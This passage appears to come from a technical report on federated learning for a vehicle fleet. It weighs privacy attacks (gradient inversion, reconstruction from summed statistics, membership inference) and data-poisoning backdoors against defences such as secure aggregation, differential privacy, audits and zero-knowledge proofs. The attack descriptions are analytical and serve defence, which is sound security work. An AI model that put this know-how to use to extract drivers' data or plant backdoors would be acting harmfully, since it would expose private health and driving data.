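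Whether a model update is personal data therefore depends partly on how well attacks work. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The paper adds that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are assessed.

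### Exact training from sums

The TEACHING project based its privacy claim on keeping raw data in the car. Bacciu and colleagues argued that this gave an excellent trade-off between accuracy and privacy, because echo state networks lose no accuracy when a fleet trains them in a particular way.

The usual way to fit the output weights $W$ of such a network is ridge regression, as *Sparse Federated Echo State Networks for Time-Series Classification via Smooth-L1 Regularization* (2026) notes. It minimises the squared error plus a small penalty $\beta$ on large weights. If the columns of $S$ are the network's internal states, for example 100 numbers for each moment, and the columns of $Y$ are the correct outputs, the solution is

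$$W = Y S^T \,(S S^T + \beta I)^{-1}$$

Both products are sums over moments, so it does not matter which car recorded which moment. Bacciu, Di Sarli and colleagues, in *Federated Reservoir Computing Neural Networks*, used this in 2021 to train the network in a single round. Each car $c$ computes

$$A_c = Y_c S_c^T, \qquad B_c = S_c S_c^T + \beta_c I$$

and the server adds up the matrices and calculates $W = \big(\sum_c A_c\big)\big(\sum_c B_c\big)^{-1}$. This is exactly the model that central training on all the data would give, provided that every car uses the same fixed random weights.

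A simpler case is fitting a line through the origin, $y = wx$, without a penalty. Car A holds the records $(x,y) = (1,1)$ and $(2,3)$, and sends $\sum xy = 7$ and $\sum x^2 = 5$. Car B holds only $(3,3)$, and sends 9 and 9. The server adds up each sum across the cars and divides the totals, which gives the best slope for all three records, 16/14, about 1.14. Averaging the cars' own best slopes, 1.4 and 1.0, would give 1.2, or 1.27 if the server weighted them by the number of records.

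Bacciu and colleagues tested the method on WESAD, the stress dataset that TEACHING's demonstrator used. Nine people acted as clients and three others as test subjects, and the network had to tell stress from amusement, meditation and a neutral state. The exact method classified 77.9% of the test recordings correctly, the same as central training, and this match is mathematically guaranteed. Federated averaging reached 75.8%, but with only three test subjects, this difference is weak evidence that the exact method works better for new drivers.

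The exact method suits the example fleet well because a car can add each day's products to its running totals and delete the recordings. With 100 states and one output, the car sends 5,150 distinct numbers, no matter how long it has been driving.

### Working back from the sums

Bacciu and colleagues also claimed that the server cannot recover the training data from these matrices, but they gave no proof. Car B is a counterexample. Since $x^2 = 9$ and $xy = 9$, its record is either (3,3) or (−3,−3). If $x$ is a heart rate, which cannot be negative, the record must be (3,3).

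Car A is safer because its two sums depend on four unknown numbers. But if the server knows that all the readings are positive whole numbers, it can work out that the $x$ values are 1 and 2, the only ones whose squares add up to 5. The $y$ values must then be 1 and 3, 3 and 2, or 5 and 1, which leaves three possibilities instead of infinitely many.

The same can happen in an echo state network. If a car's sums cover a single moment, $B_c$ reveals the state up to its sign. The server knows the fixed random weights, so it can usually calculate the sensor readings from the state. In the example estimator, each moment adds three unknowns (a heart rate, a skin conductance and a label), so the 5,150 shared numbers exceed the number of unknowns for up to about 1,700 moments, or 28 minutes of driving at one reading per second. This count doesn't prove that recovery is possible, since similar states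 give nearly redundant equations and rounding may hide the small differences between them, but a claim that recovery is impossible needs an argument.

*Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) tests such a reconstruction on tables of zeros and ones. The attack gives the matrix of summed products to a solver, which searches for a table that fits. The search becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Adding noise to the matrix, even at moderate privacy settings, reduced the chance of recovering a whole table to nearly zero.

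Running totals can also reveal a single day's data. If the car sends its totals every night, the server can subtract Monday's from Tuesday's to get the sums for Tuesday alone, which may cover only one short trip.

Sending gradients instead does not help much either. For car B, the gradient of the squared error at slope $w$ is $2(9w - 9)$. It is −18 at $w = 0$ and 18 at $w = 2$, which is enough to calculate both sums. With 100 weights, 101 rounds at suitably different weight values would be enough if the car's data stayed the same and it sent exact gradients.

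In federated averaging, each client sends the result of several noisy steps, which makes the calculation less exact. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) shows that someone who only observes the messages may still be able to estimate the model that best fits one client's data and use it to infer a sensitive attribute of that client. The analysis assumes, among other things, that the client's data are varied enough to determine all the weights.

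### Gradient inversion

Larger networks have no closed-form solution, so the cars have to send gradients or changed weights. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the observed one, $g^*$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x,y),\; g^*\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the training error and $d$ for a measure of distance.

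Sometimes no search is needed. If car B fits $y = wx + b$ and starts from $w = b = 0$, its error is −3, so the gradient is −18 for $w$ and −6 for $b$. Dividing −18 by −6 gives $x = 3$, this time with the correct sign. With several records, each gradient is a sum, so this division no longer works.

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how attacks have since expanded to large batches, text, and leakage that accumulates over many rounds. Valadi and colleagues tested how well such attacks work on modern vision networks. They gave the attacker favorable conditions, one image per update and a known label, but assumed that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from the updates it receives.

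The attack's success depended on small design choices. It recovered recognisable structure from one version of ResNet18, an image classifier, but failed on another version of the same size that differed mainly in the order of operations within each block. It also failed on all three object detectors tested when they trained normally. It recovered a faint image from one detector, YOLOv8-nano, but only when the normalisation layers used stored averages instead of statistics from the current image, a setting developers don't use to train it. Among five modern classifiers with larger images, the attack produced a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure only for Swin-T.

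Valadi and colleagues also examined why the attack failed on the detectors. At points on a path from random noise to the true image, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same size. During normal training, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image in 88 to 97% of comparisons. An attacker who chooses steps by how much they improve the match therefore has little to guide them to the image.

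These results are fairly reassuring for a camera network that a fleet trains with an honest server. They don't cover servers that alter the model to extract data, or attackers who already know what typical images look like. Valadi and colleagues cite GradViT, an attack that used such knowledge to reconstruct images from the gradients of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They also leave open whether their conclusions apply to other types of data. The distress estimator has far fewer inputs than a camera network and only one trained layer, so its updates may be much easier to invert.

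Standard attacks are hard to apply to learned driving policies because, as *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a reconstruction can match the gradient but violate the dynamics of the environment. For example, the gap between two cars might double while both hold the same speed. However, an attacker who knows the equations of motion could use them to reject impossible reconstructions.

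### Membership inference

An attacker may learn private information without reconstructing any data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's data and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a manufacturer trained a special estimator on drivers with heart disease, confirming that a driver's data was used would reveal the diagnosis.

Such attacks work because models tend to do better on their training data. An attacker can therefore guess that a recording was used for training whenever the model classifies it correctly. When Bacciu and colleagues trained on only a quarter of their nine training subjects, the network classified 93.1% of the training recordings correctly but only 66.0% of those from new people. The attacker would then be right about 93.1% of the training recordings and 34.0% of the others, or about 64% overall if half of the recordings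 come from each group. With all nine subjects, the accuracies were 83.8% and 77.9%, and the same attack would be right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

A model with 100 trained weights and data from thousands of cars should have an even smaller gap. But an attacker with an hour of someone's recordings could combine thousands of these guesses. The attacker could also compare the model's error on a record with the errors of similar models trained without that record, which is more sensitive than checking whether the model's answer is correct.

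### Hiding each update behind a mask

The exact method uses only the totals over all cars, so secure aggregation can hide each car's sums from the server. Cars A and B agree on a secret random number, say 100. Car A adds it to its sum of 7 and sends 107, and car B subtracts it from its sum of 9 and sends −91. The server adds these and gets 16, the correct total. The cars mask $\sum x^2$ in the same way, with a different random number.

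With more cars, every pair shares a mask, which one car adds and the other subtracts. Real protocols use whole numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large value, like hours on a clock. Each mask is equally likely to be any value in that range, so a masked number on its own reveals nothing about the original.

If car B loses its connection after car A has sent 107, the server cannot remove the mask of 100. The cars therefore split the secrets used to generate their masks into shares and distribute them in advance, so that enough of the remaining cars can help remove a missing car's masks. Each car also adds a second mask of its own. Without it, the server could pretend that a slow car had dropped out, have the others reveal its shared masks, and then read its update when it arrived. For each car, the others reveal either the shared masks or the second mask, but never both.

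If a car drops out before its data enter the total, training still produces the exact centralized solution for the cars that took part, as Alsulaimawi (2026) shows in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*.

Secure aggregation does not limit what anyone can infer from the total. With two cars, car A can subtract its own 7 from the total of 16 and learn car B's 9. With 1,000 cars, the server could do the same if it controlled 999 of them. It could also compare the totals from two nights when all but one of the same cars took part, if the other cars' data had not changed. If only one car contributed to a matrix entry, the total for that entry is that car's value.

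A dishonest server can also send different models to different cars, an attack cited in *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025). It chooses the models so that every car except its target returns an update of zero, which makes the total equal to the target's update. The cars can prevent this by checking that they have all received the same model before they take part. Masks also don't hide that a car connected, when it connected, or from which network.

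### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the result itself. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contribution and for every set $R$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one contribution can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular driver's data were in the training set, seeing the published model can raise that estimate to at most 23%.

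The parameter $\delta$ allows rare exceptions and should be well below one divided by the number of people. A procedure that published each car's raw data with probability $10^{-5}$ would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, but it would expose one car on average in a fleet of 100,000.

The usual way to meet the definition for sums is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise. The amount depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$, the furthest that one contribution can move the sum. A sufficient standard deviation is

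$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\Delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 4.8. This is somewhat more than needed, as an exact calculation gives 3.7. Lowering $\delta$ to $10^{-7}$, which would suit the example fleet better, raises the formula's result only to 5.7.

Raw sums have no fixed sensitivity, because a reading could be any size. Each contributor therefore clips its contribution, shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer. With a limit of 1, car A's pair (7, 5) becomes (0.81, 0.58) and car B's (9, 9) becomes (0.71, 0.71). The slope from the new totals is 1.18 instead of 1.14, so the result no longer matches central training exactly, even before anyone adds noise.

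### One record or a whole driver

The definition leaves open what counts as one contribution. Item-level privacy protects a single record, such as half a second of heart-rate data, while user-level privacy protects everything one car contributes. A person's resting heart rate affects thousands of records, so item-level privacy does little to protect that person.

Alsulaimawi describes a guarantee for "each client's local dataset", but the calculation limits the length of a single record, so the guarantee is item-level. The calculation also sets the noise for the two matrices separately. A car sends both, and together they can have a length of up to 1.41, so the noise should be 1.41 times as large.

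For user-level privacy, each car could average its products over all its recordings and clip the average so that the car's whole contribution has a length of at most 1. In the example fleet, this protects everyone who uses the car, but a person who drives two of the fleet's cars contributes twice and gets a weaker guarantee.

The choice between user-level and item-level privacy matters a great deal on WESAD. Bacciu and colleagues reached their 77.9% accuracy without differential privacy. With nine training subjects and user-level privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, noise of 4.8 on the sum would be about 0.5 on the average. All entries lie between −1 and 1 and most would be far smaller, so the result would be useless. With item-level privacy, the average covers thousands of half-second recordings per person, so the noise on it would be around 0.0001. A study could therefore report almost undiminished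 accuracy on this dataset at $\varepsilon = 1$ and still offer its participants very little protection. A stress detector's accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ means little unless the study also reports the level of privacy and the number of people.

### Where to add the noise

Suppose 1,000 cars contribute to a sum with sensitivity 1. If a trusted party adds noise of 4.8 once, the average has an error of 4.8/1,000, or about 0.005. Without a trusted party, each car has to add noise of 4.8 to its contribution before sending it. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the sum has noise of $4.8\sqrt{1000}$, or about 153, and the average has an error of about 0.15.

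Secure aggregation with distributed noise achieves nearly the smaller error without a trusted party:

1. Each car clips its contribution.
2. It adds noise with a standard deviation of $4.8/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.15. On its own, this is far too little to protect the car.
3. It masks the result and sends it.
4. The server computes the total, in which the 1,000 small amounts of noise combine to 4.8.

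The server never sees a car's value with only that car's small amount of noise added. If some cars drop out or reveal their noise to the server, the rest must still add enough noise in total. To allow for 200 such cars, each car adds noise of $4.8/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.17, which raises the error of the average only from 0.0048 to 0.0054 when every car takes part. The masks work with whole numbers, so the cars must draw whole-number noise, which needs a slightly different proof. A trusted execution environment on the server could add the noise instead, but the privacy guarantee would then depend on that hardware.

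An error of 0.005 may still be too large. If the vector of 100 state values has a length of at most 1, the 100 diagonal entries of the averaged matrix add up to at most 1, so they are about 0.01 on average, only twice the error. Calculating the weights also requires inverting the matrix, which can greatly amplify the errors. Alsulaimawi warns of such instability for $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, and in that case recommends secure aggregation, so that the noise enters only once, or a method with many rounds. A larger fleet helps more. With 100,000 cars, adding noise once gives an error of 0.00005, or 0.5% of a typical diagonal entry.

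### A year of updates

Privacy loss accumulates when the same cars contribute repeatedly. For Gaussian noise, $k$ releases with noise $\sigma$ reveal as much as one release with noise $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. To keep $\varepsilon = 1$ for a year of nightly training, each night's sum needs $\sqrt{365}$, or 19, times as much noise as a single release would, which is about 93. With 1,000 cars, the average would then have an error of 0.09, nine times a typical diagonal entry.

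Alsulaimawi presents this as an argument for training in a single round. The exact method avoids the hundreds of rounds that federated averaging may need for one model. But people's driving changes, so the manufacturer will want new models, and every release that uses a car's data adds to the privacy loss. Training each new model only on new recordings would keep the item-level loss from growing, but not the user-level loss.

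The manufacturer could train monthly instead, which needs $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the noise of a single release. Or it could keep the nightly schedule but pick 1,000 of the 100,000 cars each time, so that each car takes part about four times a year. If each car enforces a limit of four times a year, twice the noise of a single release is enough. Monthly training with the whole fleet is more accurate, with an error of about 0.0002 compared with 0.01 for the nightly selection.

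### Testing the claim

A mistake in the code can invalidate the privacy guarantee without affecting the model's accuracy. For example, a programmer might clip the average instead of each car's contribution, or reuse the same random numbers every night. A privacy audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the system.

The auditor invents an extreme contribution, called a canary, and trains the model many times with it and many times without it. For each model, a membership inference attack guesses whether the canary was in the data. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, the rate of correct detections can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false alarms, plus $\delta$. The observed rates therefore give a lower limit on the true $\varepsilon$:

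$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\text{detection rate} - \delta}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose the attack detects the canary in 300 of 1,000 models trained with it and raises a false alarm for 50 of 1,000 trained without it. The lower limit on $\varepsilon$ is then $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence reduces the limit to about 1.4, so a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$ must still be wrong.

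An auditor who knows the mechanism can set a stricter test. With noise of 4.8 and a sensitivity of 1, the best possible attack with 50 false alarms would detect the canary only about 75 times in 1,000, whereas $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow about 136. A result of 110 would therefore point to a fault even though it is within the limit for the stated $\varepsilon$.

A low audit result does not prove that the system is private, because a better attack might have succeeded. The audit must also give the attacker everything the real adversary would have. Someone who buys a car has only the finished model, whereas the server has every total it has computed.

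Auditing the distress estimator takes little compute, since each training run only adds new noise to the same sums and solves a small linear system. Training a large perception network 2,000 times would take far too much compute, so auditors insert many canaries into a single run and count how many the attack identifies, which gives a looser limit. Both audits test only the code that the auditor runs, so the manufacturer still needs remote attestation to show that the cars run the same code.

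## Checking updates that the server cannot read

When a manufacturer uses secure aggregation to hide drivers' updates from the server, it also hides updates from dishonest drivers. The server then cannot compare individual updates, as robust averaging requires.

Suppose in the earlier two-car example, car A reports 7 for $\sum xy$ but car B reports 9,000 instead of 9. The server can compute only the total, 9,007, which gives a slope of 643 instead of 1.14. It can detect the error but cannot identify which car sent the false value, so it can only discard the round. Car B can send another false value the next night.

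If each car must prove that its value lies between −10 and 10, B can still send −10, which makes the total −3 and the slope −0.21. The proof limits the damage one car can do but does not show that the car sent its true value.

The limit is more useful in a larger fleet. If 500 cars hold A's data and 500 hold B's, the slope is again 1.14. One car that sends −10 instead of 9 changes it by less than 0.003, but a hundred such cars lower it to 0.87. In general, $f$ dishonest cars among $n$ can move the average by at most $20f/n$, so a single dishonest car has less influence as the fleet grows, but a fixed percentage of dishonest cars does not.

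The other sum, $\sum x^2$, needs a stricter limit. If B could send any value between −10 and 10, it could send −5, which would make the total 0 and the slope undefined. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the proof should require a value between 0 and 10. For the distress estimator, the car would have to prove that a whole matrix is a possible sum of products, which is harder than proving a limit on each entry.

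### Proofs attached to each update

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server:

1. The car rounds each number in its update to a small whole number $w$ and sends a commitment, $g^w h^r$. Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group, and $r$ is the car's secret mask. The commitment hides $w$, but the car cannot later claim that it stood for a different number.
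2. The car attaches a proof that every $w$ lies in the allowed range, or that the squares of all the $w$ add up to less than a limit.
3. The server checks the proofs and discards any update that fails.
4. The server multiplies the remaining commitments, which adds up their exponents. The cars help it remove the combined mask, which leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the $w$. The sum is small enough for the server to find by searching.

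In ordinary secure aggregation, a car can make the total wrong by using the wrong mask. For example, B could prove that its value is 9 and then subtract a mask of 1,100 instead of 100, which would lower the total by 1,000. In RoFL, each car therefore also sends $g^r$ so that the server can check that the masks cancel. If they don't, the server abandons the round and tries again with other cars, so a cheating car can still waste time.

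The updates stay private even if the server is dishonest and works with some of the clients, but the limits are enforced only if the server follows the protocol. The server learns the sum and that each accepted update is within the limit.

The limit should be close to the size of a typical honest update. Lycklama and colleagues had good results with a limit of 1.5 times the median of the sizes clients report. Clients don't need to prove these sizes, because a minority of liars cannot move the median far. But the server learns the size of each car's update, which may reveal whose driving was unusual.

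In the earlier example of six cars, the median update size is 1.05 and the limit is 1.58. This limit shrinks the icy car's update from 3.0 to 1.58 and makes the average 1.13, slightly more than the trimmed mean of 1.08. An attacker in place of the icy car could send −1.58 and lower the average to 0.60, while the trimmed mean would be 1.0. A size limit thus keeps slightly more of the rare experience but protects less well against an attacker.

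Clients can also prove more about an update than its size. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule called FLTrust, in which a server trains on a small clean dataset to get a reference update. Each car scales its own update to the length of the reference and multiplies it by the cosine of the angle between the two, or by 0 if the cosine is negative. It then encrypts the result and proves that it followed these steps. One server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. A second server holds the decryption key and decrypts only the total. If the two servers cooperated, they could read every update. The second server also generates the keys for the proofs, and everyone has to trust it to do so honestly.

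An attacker can still choose the direction of its update. It can move the total furthest sideways by sending an update at 45 degrees to the reference, where the cosine is 0.71 and the weighted update moves the total sideways by half the length of the reference. The clean dataset also determines which updates count as normal. If it contains no icy roads, the car on icy roads may get a low weight, but the manufacturer can fix this by adding icy-road data.

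Fan and colleagues report that ByzSFL takes 38 seconds per round for a model with 19,000 weights, compared with 122 and 131 seconds for RoFL. The RoFL figures are the same as those Lycklama and colleagues published for their protocol without optimisations. The optimised versions took 20 and 26 seconds, so it is doubtful that ByzSFL is faster.

In the 20-second version, the server checks only a random selection of weights, which it picks after the cars have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of all weights break the limit, a check of about 3,700 randomly chosen weights misses the violation with a probability of $10^{-8}$. An attack that exceeds the limit in just a few weights might still go undetected.

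### Two servers that compute on shares

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, describe how two servers can run Krum, or any other rule based on distances, without either of them seeing an update:

1. Each car splits every number into two random parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each server. Car A might split 7 into 30 and −23, and car B might split 9 into 52 and −43.
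2. Each server subtracts A's part from B's. The first gets 22 and the second gets −20. Together these make 2, the difference $d$ between the two cars, which neither server knows.
3. To square $d$, the servers use random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, which someone has split between them in advance. They reveal only $d-a$ and $d-b$ to each other and calculate

$$d^2 = c + (d-a)\,b + (d-b)\,a + (d-a)(d-b)$$

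4. The second server receives the squared distances between all pairs of cars and runs Krum on them. It splits the resulting weights, which are 1 for a selected car and 0 for the others, into two parts as well. The servers then multiply the updates by these weights in the same way, and the first server publishes the result.

With $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the servers reveal −3 and −1, and the formula gives 15 − 9 − 5 + 3 = 4. Each server can calculate its own part of this sum, so $d$ stays hidden from the first server. The final result is the same as when Krum runs on readable updates.

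The method requires both servers to follow the protocol and never combine their parts. Companies that use federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers. A car manufacturer could ask a regulator or a motoring association to run the second server. A supplier that depends on the manufacturer for business would be a less convincing choice.

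The second server also learns the distance between every pair of updates. He and colleagues consider this leak marginal for large networks, which seems right, but it matters more for small models. Suppose the second server controls car A and knows it sent 7. A squared distance of 4 then means that car B sent 5 or 9, and the distance to one more known car would show which. For an update of 100 numbers, 101 known updates are generally enough to calculate an unknown one, much as distances to several satellites determine a position. For an update of a million numbers, the server would need roughly a million known updates.

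The tests by He and colleagues used only five clients, which form 10 pairs. A thousand cars would form 499,500 pairs, so with the test network's 1.2 million weights, the servers would have to do about 600 billion hidden multiplications per round.

### Sharing the computation among the cars

The manufacturer can avoid a second server if the cars compute the distances themselves. In *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023), each car cuts its update into $K$ pieces and uses them, along with some random values, as the coefficients of a polynomial. It then sends every other car the polynomial's value at a different point. Anyone with enough of these values can reconstruct the update, but a few of them reveal nothing about it.

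The car then repeats this with the pieces in reverse order, which makes it possible to calculate distances. The sums of cars A and B are (7, 5) and (9, 9), so they differ by (2, 4). Without the random coefficients, multiplying the two polynomials for this difference gives

$$(2+4x)(4+2x) = 8 + 20x + 8x^2$$

The coefficient of $x$ is $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$, the squared distance. Each car multiplies the values it holds and sends the result to the server, which reconstructs the product from these results. Further random terms hide the other coefficients, and an error-correcting code removes a limited number of false results. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces which cars it selected. Each car then adds up the values it holds from the selected cars, and the server reconstructs the total from these sums.

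The designer must fix in advance how many cars may drop out, share information or send false data. A trusted authority must also generate the parameters for the commitments that prevent cars from changing their data midway. The server learns the total of the selected updates and the distance between every pair of updates.

For $N$ cars and an update of $L$ numbers, each car sends

$$\frac{2N}{K}\,L + \frac{3N(N-1)}{2}$$

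numbers. With 1,000 cars and allowances for 200 dropouts, 100 colluding cars and 100 liars, $K$ can be at most 200. Each car then sends $10L$ plus about 1.5 million numbers. The distress estimator's update has only 5,150 numbers, so almost all of this traffic comes from the second term. Dividing the fleet into groups of 100 would shrink that term to about 15,000, but each car would be hidden among fewer others.

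The server could instead run a robust rule on the updates using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting them. In a test by Fan and colleagues, this took 3,224 seconds per round for 19,000 weights, about 85 times as long as their proof-based method.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does without a central server and reduces the median to a series of yes-or-no questions. For each weight, every car answers whether its value is at most some number $p$. It splits its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, among a small committee of other participants. The committee checks that the hidden answer $b$ satisfies $b(1-b)=0$, which only 0 and 1 do, and replaces invalid answers with 0. Committees add up the answers and pass the totals up a tree. The top committee adds noise for privacy, publishes the count and picks the next $p$ by halving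 the remaining range.

Suppose the honest cars hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the sixth car always answers 1, and there is no noise. The search starts with the range from −2 to 2. At $p = 0$ the count is 1, fewer than the four needed for a majority, so the median must be higher. At $p = 1$ the count is 4, so the median is at most 1. After ten questions, the remaining range is 0.004 wide, with 1.0 as its upper end. A lying car can change each count by only 1, however extreme its false value.

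This works if fewer than a quarter of the participants are dishonest and messages arrive within a known time. It reveals only the noisy counts, which disclose much less than the distances revealed by the previous schemes. But calculations on hidden data take a lot of resources, which limits the choice of rule. Touat and colleagues compared their median with a more complex filter, which they consider to need too many resources to run on hidden data. They used digit data in which about half of the participants had mostly one digit, and a quarter of all participants were attackers. Under one attack, accuracy fell to 18% with the median but stayed at 97% with the filter.

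### What a car could manage

The table compares what each method requires of a client. The figures for the last two methods were calculated, not measured. The ByzSecAgg figures are based on 1,000 cars, the allowances above and 32 bytes per number.

| Method | Model size | Computing time per client | Data per client | Data for the estimator's 5,150 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size proofs, Lycklama and colleagues | 262,000 weights | 477 to 514 s on a small cloud machine | 51 to 75 MB | About 1.5 MB |
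| FLTrust proofs, Fan and colleagues | 304,000 weights, two clients | 84 s on a desktop computer | 128 MB | About 2.5 MB |
| Two servers, He and colleagues | 1.2 million weights, five clients | Little beyond training | Up to twice the plain update | About 0.04 MB |
| Coded shares, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues | 262,000 weights | Not included in the calculation | About 130 MB | About 50 MB |
| Median by counting, Touat and colleagues | One weight, 1,000 participants | Not included in the calculation | 392 GB for the busiest participant | About 2 million GB |

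The small cloud machine, with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, is the closest of these to a car's computer. It would take about ten seconds to produce the size proofs when scaled down to the distress estimator. The estimator probably needs finer rounding than the 8 bits Lycklama and colleagues used for many of their tests, because 8-bit steps would be nearly as large as a typical matrix entry. Using 16 bits might double the time, which is still easily acceptable for a parked car.

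A perception network with 10 million weights would need more than five hours of computing and 2 to 3 GB of uploads per round. Random checks could cut the computing time by a factor of ten or more, but would not reduce the uploads. That much data might be acceptable for a few training rounds a year over a home connection, but not every night over a mobile link. The server also needs 20 seconds to check each car's update of 262,000 weights, so checking 1,000 cars takes over five hours on one machine, although several machines can share the work.

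The two-server method is the easiest for the car, which only has to send its update in two parts. The median by counting is impractical, because at 50 megabits per second the busiest participant would need about 17 hours to transfer the data for a single weight. With a million participants, about 90% of the busiest participant's traffic comes from generating the privacy noise jointly, so a way to do this with less communication would greatly reduce that traffic.

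### Size limits and backdoors

The attacks described earlier got past clipping, but experiments by Lycklama and colleagues only partly support the conclusion that size limits are pointless against backdoors on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 30 of 3,383 clients per round and an image classifier with 40 of 100. The attacker targeted either common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, or rare ones, such as sevens written in the European style.

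Without a limit on update size, a single client could plant a backdoor for common inputs in one round by making its update 30 or 100 times larger. A limit stopped both this attack and one-round attacks on rare inputs. When an attacker took part in every round, a limit of 1.5 times the median kept the success rate on common inputs below 10%.

On rare inputs, however, the persistent attacker eventually succeeded despite the limit. The backdoor worked on half of the targeted inputs after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for images. Adding a small pixel pattern to common inputs made them as easy to attack as rare ones, so an attacker who can put a sticker on a sign may not need a naturally rare scene. A proof of an update's size also cannot detect an attacker who mislabels its training data but otherwise follows the protocol.

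Lycklama and colleagues reply that an attacker is unlikely to be selected round after round unless it controls more than 1% of all clients. This again protects small fleets less. Their persistent attacker controlled 2.5 to 3.3% of the clients in each round. If clients are selected at random, that share corresponds to 2,500 to 3,300 cars in the example fleet, but only five to seven of the haulage company's 200 lorries. An attacker with a smaller share might also succeed, but more slowly.

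Running Krum on hidden updates would not solve the problem either, because the earlier attacks also got past Krum. A size limit is still worth having for a perception network because it prevents the easiest attack, in which one car corrupts the model in one night. The distress estimator also has the nightly check that compares its new weights with the certified version. This check examines the finished model, so it works just as well when the individual updates are hidden.

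## What privacy noise and robust averaging cost together

Cryptographic checks on hidden updates restrict the choice of robust rule, and most do not limit what the finished model reveals. A simpler option is for each car to add privacy noise to its update and send it unmasked. The server can then run any robust rule, and the noise protects drivers from both the server and anyone who obtains the model. But the noise also makes the robust rule less effective.

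### How noise hides a lie

The five honest updates in the earlier example, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, have an average of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10. An attacker who wants to stay within one standard deviation of the average can send 0.94, which lowers the average of all six cars by 0.02. Now suppose every honest car adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise prevents an observer from telling which car had the 1.2, but it also makes the honest updates ten times as scattered, so the attacker can send 0.04 without standing out and lower the average by 0.17.

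The problem grows with the size of the model. Noise with standard deviation $s$ on each of $d$ weights moves the whole update by about $s\sqrt{d}$, while clipping limits the length of the update before noise is added to a fixed maximum. With $s = 1$, the noise moves the update by about 10 for a model with 100 weights and about 5,060 for one with 25.6 million. Under the $(f,\kappa)$ criterion, an aggregation rule's squared error can be as large as $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, and the noise adds $ds^2$ to that variance.

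### The claim that the two are incompatible

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that the classical methods for privacy and robustness do not combine in practice. They required the robust rule's output to point, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient $g$. The only known way to prove this was to show that the honest gradients vary little compared with the length of $g$. With privacy noise, the condition becomes

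$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d s^2}}{\|g\|} \le k, \qquad s = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the honest gradients before noise, $C$ is the maximum length of a gradient and $b$ is the number of records a client uses per step. The constant $k$ depends on the robust rule and the share of attackers. Since $g$ is never longer than $C$, the condition can hold for a large model only if $b$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ or the share of attackers shrinks.

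Guerraoui and colleagues say that ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, requires a $b$ of more than 5,000, which they call clearly impractical. With 10% attackers, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and ε close to 1, their inequality for one of the better rules gives about 15,000 for ResNet-50, but only 30 for a distress estimator with 100 weights.

Guerraoui and colleagues tested privacy noise and robust averaging together on a small model with 69 weights that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were attackers. With 10 records per step, the noise alone seriously hampered training. With 50, the model withstood either the noise or the attack but did noticeably worse with both. With 500, it withstood both together. They therefore described the conflict as hard to resolve in practice rather than strictly impossible.

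They also acknowledged that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that violates it may still work. Every rule violates it near the end of training, even without privacy noise, because the true gradient approaches zero while the variance usually does not, so the ratio eventually exceeds any $k$. In their 2023 paper on the privacy-robustness-utility trilemma, Allouah and colleagues dropped the condition and asked how good the final model can be.

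### The lower bound for a curious server

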